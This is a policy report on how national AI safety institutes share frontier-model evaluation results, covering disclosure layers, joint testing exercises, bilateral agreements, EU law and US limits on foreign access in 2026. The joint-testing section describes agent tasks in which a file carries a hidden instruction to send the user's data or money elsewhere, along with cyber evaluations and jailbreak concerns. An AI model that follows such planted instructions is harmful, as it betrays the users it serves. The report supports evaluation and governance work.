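"Evaluation results" is too broad a category for deciding what to share. Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended company network, partly by exploiting two previously unknown flaws in a popular remote-access program. The institute could divide its report into six layers and decide separately who gets each one.

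| Layer | What a recipient could do | What a thief could do | Who would bear the commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning:** an unreleased model can take over well-defended networks | Install updates faster and rehearse for an attack | Learn that such an attack is possible | The developer, if people can guess which one it is |
| **Score:** 8 of 10 attempts succeeded | Judge how reliable the attack is and compare models | Decide whether the model is worth stealing or copying | The developer, because competitors learn how good its next product is |
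| **Conditions:** the model version, token limit, safeguards and defences | Judge whether the result applies to its own networks | Estimate the cost of an attack and see which defences it hasn't faced | The developer, if the conditions reveal its costs or plans |
| **Elicitation method:** the prompts, tools and software around the model | Repeat the test or try it on another model | Get better attacks out of a model they already have | Whoever developed the method |
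| **Transcripts:** everything the model wrote and did | Look for errors in the test and train defenders | Copy the attack or train another model on it | The developer, because competitors could also train on them |
| **Vulnerabilities:** the two flaws in the program | Disconnect the program and look for break-ins | Attack organisations that use it | The program's maker and its customers |

The layers can also reveal more together than separately. There are so few frontier developers that a rumour about a release may be enough to identify the company behind an anonymous warning.

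The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes similar distinctions for tests of biological capabilities. It generally recommends publishing main findings and limitations, sharing detailed methods only with trusted experts and agencies, and restricting specific vulnerabilities to those who need them to manage the risk. Many of the experts consulted wanted to publish elicitation methods too, but there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it. One compromise is to publish how many hours the testers spent, or that the model had access to tools, without giving the full method. In the network example, this would help a government judge how easily an attacker could reproduce the result, but wouldn't show the attacker how.

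The Forum also says that the right level of disclosure can depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous. When a model does cross a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level, so the public could learn less about dangerous models than about safer ones.

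The two software flaws need separate treatment. The institute should tell the program's maker first, because the maker can repair them for everybody. Meanwhile, it could give other governments the program's name and advice on protecting it, but not instructions for exploiting the flaws. For vulnerabilities in AI models themselves, the Forum suggests disclosing them more widely after a repair or a set period, such as 12 months.

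Releasing a model changes the risk of sharing each layer differently. Once the model is public, sharing the warning and the score harms its developer much less. Sharing the elicitation method may become more dangerous, because anyone who steals it can now try it on the model.

### Can anyone check a warning?

A government that receives only the one-line warning can't tell whether the test was any good. AISI's Zero Energy result, for example, depended on how long each attempt could run, which a one-line warning wouldn't include. The layers that are safest to share are also the hardest to check. Services Australia could confirm the flaw in its Medicare portal because it had a specific flaw to look for.

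But a government doesn't need proof before taking precautions that cause little disruption, such as telling hospitals to install their updates sooner. It would reasonably want to see the test conditions before telling them to disconnect important systems for a week.

A second institute could also examine the full evidence and tell other governments whether it agrees. AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can assess a model together, but it doesn't show that a third government would trust their conclusions. Too many warnings could make governments stop paying attention. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee that information channels should focus on what recipients can act on rather than bury that in technical detail. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, so this is the industry's view, but it is good advice for institutes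 too.

### Does a score help rivals?

Thurnherr worries that leaked results could point competitors towards research they wouldn't otherwise have considered promising. Pistillo and Stix also cite concerns that results could spread dangerous capabilities or encourage developers to race. This objection to sharing is conjecture for now, because they treat these effects as assumptions and neither paper gives an example of a leaked score that changed a rival's research.

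Rivals probably learn little from most benchmark scores. Developers publish many to advertise their models, and competitors can often see where the field is going. Meserole cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%. Someone following the trend wouldn't have been very surprised by either result.

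AISI, however, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed above its own trend for cyber tasks. A rival could infer from such a surprising score that a new approach is working, but these are also the scores other governments most need to hear about. An institute could reduce the risk by reporting that the model succeeded in "most attempts", without the exact number or the method. The objection to sharing is more convincing for elicitation methods and transcripts, because they contain techniques a competitor could use directly.

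### Would every institute make the same mistake?

If institutes all use the same test, they may all get the same wrong answer. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and leaves it for future work. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy was a real error that shows how this could happen. In a hypothetical case, another institute copies the network without noticing the error and gets a similarly distorted result, and the agreement between the two might look like confirmation.

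Sharing can also expose mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements, which is especially useful because developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure. Institutes could share software and reporting standards while at least one institute builds its own tasks for each major risk. This would take extra staff time and make results harder to compare, but matching results from two different tests would be much better evidence than from two copies of the same test.

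### Would developers stop cooperating?

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it, and institutes would then have far fewer findings to share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. That is plausible, but the Forum represents companies that would benefit from stronger legal protection. Neither the Forum nor Thurnherr gives a case of a developer withdrawing access because of a leak. The White House's request, not a leak, interrupted AISI's access in September 2026.

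Some evidence suggests that companies may still cooperate when findings are published. Three more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, weeks after AISI published its Mythos results, and four companies let METR publish its report without a veto. But neither case involved a leak, and Gold reports that the White House was then considering a formal review of new models, which may have encouraged companies to cooperate.

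Developers may also worry about what their own government will do with a finding. Hersman (2026) says in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that trust between the US government and AI companies was low after the government forced Anthropic to take down two models in June. Stricter secrecy towards foreign governments wouldn't solve that problem.

Before a test, institutes could reduce the risk by agreeing with the developer which layers they may share and with whom. The agreement could let them send an urgent warning without asking again, but require the developer's consent to share transcripts or elicitation methods. Meserole also asks for clear rules on when governments might have to disclose information that companies provide voluntarily. Legislation could go further by requiring companies to provide access. Thurnherr notes that institutes would then depend less on developers' goodwill and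 so be freer to share.

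## What do the institutes exchange today?

AI safety institutes openly exchange testing methods, software and some results from models already in use, mostly through the Network. Several governments have also promised to share more sensitive findings, but there is little public evidence that they do.

### Ten members and a new name

Governments agreed to create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. Their plans included running joint tests and sharing the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate", which left each member free to decide what to share, when and with whom.

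In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes an exchange of knowledge about measurement and evaluation, and doesn't mention warnings about particular models. The American member, CAISI, has broader aims. It takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI could pursue all of these aims without sharing test results with other governments.

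The latest publicly recorded meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. The members finished their first guidance document at about the same time and plan to write more, mainly about agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests, all meant mainly to improve testing methods. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from the first at the Network's launch. American, British and Singaporean experts led that test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. It covered the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it was supposed to use.

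In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and violent crime. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

These exercises showed that small changes in method can greatly change a result, so two institutes may report different scores for the same model only because they used different prompts or settings.

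### Can agents keep a secret?

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents and was the largest so far. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the tests in detail. The institutes took most of the fraud and leak tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The 158 English tasks were split evenly between fraud and leaks. The institutes translated them into eight other languages, which brought the total to about 1,500.

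The tasks covered three situations. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the user's request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to somebody else. In the third, the request was also innocent, but it was vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed. For example, a user might ask the agent to post several tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated actions such as sending a message, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

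Singapore ran a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight model (Model B) as agents. Human graders judged each agent's reasoning and actions as well as its final answer. The overall pass rate was about 40% in English, slightly higher than in the other languages taken together. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for Model A and 35% for Model B. The best pass rates in the previous exercise reached about 99%, but that exercise used conversations rather than agents, and its models and topics were different.

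An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, by refusing an innocent request or, in the vague tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A 40% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agents did something harmful in the other 60% of tasks. A bank deciding whether to use an agent would want each kind of failure counted separately.

Two more AI models graded the same runs and disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. They were more lenient than the humans in most languages. An institute that relied on such a grader to save money could easily conclude that an agent was safer than it was.

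### Hacking tests on a small budget

For the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode, which are public sets of hacking tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

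The joint exercise's result for tokens would be a poor guide to testing a frontier model, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test used about 29 times the exercise's token limit. UK AISI cautioned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit. The most useful advice was to test a comparable model at several limits first and choose a limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

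The institutes also found from reading the transcripts that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

The exercise tested few models with few variations in little time, and its statistical power was limited. The published report also withholds the names of all six models, including the AI graders. Another institute could use the report to design a better test, but a health ministry couldn't learn from it which agent to keep away from patient records.

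### Taking part without running the test

Kenya's role shows how a country can contribute to a test without gaining the ability to run one. Its researchers wrote tasks and tools about fraud, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cyber results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's role in all three exercises. They found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and they found no record that Kenya ran any.

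Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. Kenya helped design the evaluation, while the AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The published division of work doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone, so membership of the Network is weak evidence that a country can check a warning for itself.

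### What should testers write down?

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that the members agreed on after their San Diego meeting. Evaluators should set a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and choose settings that suit the test's purpose. They should check the quality of their work, describe each evaluation separately, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

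Five questions remained open:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the capability could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short?
- What information should they share, and what should they withhold?
- How flexible should a report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it?

The guidance of July 2026 turns some of the principles into instructions. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, testers should record:

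- the model's version, the company that hosted it and any known details of how it ran;
- the version of the evaluation code;
- the prompts, the reasoning effort and other settings, including those they tried and rejected;
- whether safeguards were on, and any methods for getting around them;
- the number of attempts per task and how they combined the results;
- the scoring rules and full logs, including those of any AI grader;
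- the uncertainty in the results, and any remark by the model that it might be in a test.

With these records, an institute could answer most of the questions that a score alone leaves open. The host matters because the same model can have different abilities when two companies run it differently, for example if one limits how much text it can take in.

The guidance also suggests that testers keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise, they might find a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions and overestimate the model's ability. It suggests initial trials on two to five questions, then using 70–80% of the set for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score.

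To make results comparable, the Network recommends using the same scoring rules throughout. Different prompts may be fairer, though, when the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Some of the difference between two scores may then reflect how hard the testers worked on each prompt, so they need to keep a record of their attempts.

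The guidance doesn't address the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the special problems of testing agents. Many of its recommendations would still improve a test like Zero Energy, but they don't cover the design of the simulated network or the software around the agent. The guidance is meant for independent evaluators and doesn't oblige any institute to send its records to another.

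Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous biological, chemical or cyber data and details of jailbreaks. This is close to Thurnherr's advice to share testing standards freely and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. The ten members have not agreed to adopt Canada's approach as a rule.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

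Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their institutes in April 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined the models' biological, cyber and software development skills, and published their reports after the models came out.

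These tests are the clearest public example of two governments working together on unreleased frontier models. But the developers gave both institutes access, so neither depended on the other to learn about the models. The institutes have continued to work together, for example on the Kimi K3 assessment and a paper about analysing test logs.

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in 2026. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that their institutes plan to share insights about capabilities, do joint research and exchange staff. Staff exchanges could be particularly useful to Australia's new institute, because people who have run a test know about problems that don't appear in the final report.

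The agreement between Britain and Canada goes further. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed their 2024 partnership and promised regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They also plan to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They have named a route for findings they can't publish, but haven't said which findings would use it, how quickly they would arrive or whether developers would have to agree. The two governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

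Singapore and South Korea have published more about what they exchanged. During the joint exercise, members noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. The two institutes then tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) combines the scenarios, agent software, simulated tools and scoring criteria each institute had developed. The institutes exchanged expertise about a fairly ordinary risk rather than a secret capability.

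### What can the EU pass on?

The EU's AI Office can legally require developers to share information. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, it can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation, which includes the developer's testing methods and results. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself.

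The AI Office can pass some of this on within the EU. If a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the office for help. Article 75 gives the office up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, which may be fast enough for an investigation but would be slow for a warning about an attack.

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. It also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Because this rule refers to "regulatory authorities" and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, it is unclear whether the AI Office could use it to send them a developer's documents.

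A short warning may be easier to send. The main confidentiality rules in Article 78 don't affect officials' rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. The office might therefore be able to warn another country about a danger without sharing the developer's documents. But the Act doesn't specify how much technical detail such a warning could contain.

### The Paris Declaration

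On 9 November 2026, governments and companies adopted a declaration at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

The signatories promise less about urgent information. They call rapid alert systems "essential" and want them to build on existing incident-response arrangements. But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening the exchange of information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and other early signs of harm. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They don't define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can presumably decide what to leave out of the repository.

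The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Six members of the Network are not listed: the United States, Australia, the European Union, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, so foreign governments could receive some information directly from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the American government did not sign.

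The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for the promises and no penalties for breaking them, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Other governments and companies can still join. The promise of a repository will be the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether it exists and what it contains.

### What is documented, and what is promised?

| Information | Documented exchange | Promised exchange |
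|---|---|---|
| Methods and tools | Three joint exercises, the July 2026 guidance, and the work of Singapore and South Korea | More guidance on agents, and common standards and tools under the Paris Declaration |
| Results for models already in use | Joint exercises, mostly with little-known or anonymous models, and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 | Non-sensitive findings in a public repository |
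| Results before release | British and American tests of two models in 2024 | Regular British and Canadian exchanges on frontier capabilities, which could include such results |
| Sensitive warnings and incidents | No public example between institutes in these agreements and exercises | Five Eyes channels for Britain and Canada, and the alert systems in the Paris Declaration |

The gap is widest for a country that has no access of its own. None of these agreements or exercises includes a public example of an institute giving such a country a detailed result for an unreleased model. It may still have happened, because intelligence agencies don't announce what they tell each other and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. Public sources can't show whether the results have reached Canada, Australia or anyone else.

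Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found similar gaps in a comparison of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They assessed public evidence up to the end of August 2026 on 22 indicators, such as national institutions, testing and incident reporting. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Joint exercises and the exchange of risk information across borders were also clear weaknesses. Since the comparison used only public information, it would also have missed any secret exchange.

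### The hopes of 2024

Just before the Network's launch, CSIS recommended that it start with a few achievable projects, meet about every six months and work towards a common approach to testing. The Network has done reasonably well on these points. It has completed three joint exercises and a guidance document, though more than a year passed between its launch in San Francisco and the San Diego meeting. CSIS also wanted the United States to lead and the Network to be open to new members, but Britain now coordinates it and no country or body has joined the original ten members.

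Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called for more extensive information sharing. Its paper *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that members decide what to share and then set up ways to share it. It suggested secure procedures for technical details and, eventually, a central body to pass information between institutes. It also recommended sharing some test results so that institutes without access to a model could still learn about its risks.

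The Network has announced no such body or secure procedure. More than a year after its launch, its members still listed what to share as an open question. CSIS had warned that the law might limit exchanges of sensitive information about models, so reluctance may not be the only obstacle.

Adan, Guest and Araujo also thought that methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Britain and Canada's plan to use Five Eyes channels follows that pattern. These channels may be the quickest way to share a secret finding, but six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They would need other arrangements to receive the same finding.

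## What happened when the United States limited foreign access in 2026?

Most of what an AI safety institute could tell its allies about frontier models comes from testing American companies' products. The US government limited foreign access to those products twice in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September, according to press reports, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them.

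### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. The government and the developers would choose some of those partners together. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance for a new model.

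The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

Much of the order concerns American defences. It set 30-day deadlines for protecting government systems, for a clearinghouse to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and for helping organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. It doesn't mention allied governments.

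### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered even foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

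Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Cyber Security News (2026) traced the concern to warnings from Amazon executives and NSA reviewers about possible jailbreaks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

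The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

Both provisions were an awkward fit. The second names particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including those from allied countries. The department also had not previously treated remote use of software as an export. Mayer Brown points to three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

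Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the department could reply that access amounts to releasing the technology because it makes distillation possible. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. Distillation is also laborious copying, so it is hard to see why the possibility of it should make access an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

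The government lifted the block in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it.

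Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A formal review might have given the State Department a chance to discuss the effect on allies.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing one unnamed source, that US officials had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 initially only to a small group of government-approved partners.

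Two people told CNBC that, by August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both this account and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. Companies might not have felt free to decline after seeing Anthropic lose two products for 18 days.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework that month but still hadn't published it on 10 September. The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so a developer could release an open-weight model worldwide without review.

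### The request about British testers

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September about Mythos 5.1, a newer Anthropic model that AISI hadn't been able to test. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported.

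On 24 September Politico offered an explanation, which CNA reported came from two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. They said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

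That policy must have been fairly new, because AISI had published its own test of Mythos Preview in April. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the policy if American agencies had seen that model first.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, however, it said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones.

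The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to the report, as relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Politico hadn't named Google, which makes Gemini 4 Argon, as a recipient of the request. Narayan didn't list the other models, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

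| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked two companies to hold back new models | Politico's unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico reported that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed; Anthropic said only that the model was limited to US organisations |
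| OpenAI held back a model | Nobody in these reports; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph |
| AISI was testing the latest models in October | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It may have lasted longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report, and it may never have applied to every developer. On 1 December AISI published its Zero Energy results for three OpenAI models, which it had tested without their safeguards, suggesting that AISI by then had more than ordinary public access to OpenAI's models.

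### Who should test first?

If a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, the United States gains by using it on American systems before anyone else has it, because hospitals and utilities can repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. Repairs to widely used software protect allies too. A 30-day head start is also short compared with the four to seven months that AISI estimates open-weight models take to catch up on cyber tasks.

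Restricting access could also prevent leaks. Each additional organisation with access has accounts that someone could steal and staff whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Mayer Brown criticises the June letter's legal reasoning but accepts that public evidence supports the letter's concern about foreign military intelligence. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies couldn't prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. His claim is a reason for caution about the newest models, but it also suggests that a thief would do better to target the developer than AISI.

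The allies reply that they run the same software and face the same attackers. An American patch for a browser helps a British hospital, but inspecting American networks won't reveal an old machine that the hospital has left connected to the internet. Britain's cyber agency can give better advice about such weaknesses if it knows what the new model can do.

British testing also helps American users. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and tells the companies, which try to fix them and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI can probably look for more gaps than CAISI can because its budget is much larger.

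The harm from a delay depends on how much time a country has to spare. Suppose again that attackers need 120 days to obtain a capability and Britain needs 90 to prepare. American testers find the capability on the first day. If AISI starts testing at the same time and takes three weeks to find it and warn the country, Britain is ready nine days before the attackers. If AISI has to wait 30 days before it starts, Britain is exposed for 21 days. These numbers are illustrative. Britain could also avoid the exposure without testing the model if the Americans told it what they had found.

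I think the American argument justifies a head start in repairing systems. It doesn't justify keeping AISI from testing a model during the same weeks, unless Washington fears a leak from AISI. The official quoted by Politico gave a different reason, to secure US systems first.

### How allies responded

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned after the June block that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. On 18 June, while the block was still in force, iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders of the G7 group of large democracies were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme. Lutnick used the same phrase for his exemptions eight days later, but the organisations that Anthropic then announced were all American.

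Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and promised to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". According to their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny and shared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies.

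Politico reported the White House's request less than a month later. The request is in tension with the communiqué but doesn't clearly contradict it, because the ministers set no deadline and didn't mention testing before release. US officials could still consider a 30-day wait "timely".

Britain began looking for other partners before any of this. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She insisted that this wouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that many countries had wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview. AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and published a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day the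 block ended. Britain and Canada renewed their agreement on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement.

These partners can pool staff, tests and findings, but they can't give each other an unreleased American model, so their cooperation is at best a partial substitute for access.

### The producing country's dilemma

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the government of a country whose companies develop frontier models faces a dilemma. A model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself is dangerous enough to restrict, but allied defenders need it for the same reason. Attackers can still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, so an ally can lose the best defensive tools while facing attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

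Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think that restrictions on AI could also push allies to build costly models of their own, but they doubt that most countries could succeed. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

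So they advise dependent countries to bargain for access and prepare for losing it. Governments should seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They should also keep copies of open-weight models and enough computing power to run them. Producing countries should help developers build schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when access is restricted for everyone else.

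Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June block may not be a one-off, even though Commerce lifted it within three weeks, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The September request partly supports them, although it was narrower than the June block and reportedly wasn't an export order. Their paper is a draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, and they admit that they generalise from one case.

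Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with defenders who use these models every day. The dilemma is milder for testers, because giving an institute with about 100 technical staff access to a model for weeks is much less risky than opening it to every bank and hospital in an allied country. But an institute has no good fallback. A bank that loses Mythos 5 can still defend itself with an open-weight model, though less effectively, while AISI would learn almost nothing about what Mythos 5 can do by testing an open-weight model.

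### Access that another government can suspend

An exchange that rests on voluntary access to another country's companies lasts only as long as that country's government allows it. In June the American government used an export order to limit foreign access. In September a request appears to have been enough, at least for Anthropic. AISI had no legal right to Mythos 5.1 and could only report to Parliament that it didn't have access.

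A British law requiring companies to submit their models would help AISI more in disputes with developers than in a dispute with the US government. An American company that received a British demand for a model and a US export order blocking its release would have to violate one of them or leave the British market, and it would probably obey its own government. The EU's AI Office could face the same problem despite its legal powers.

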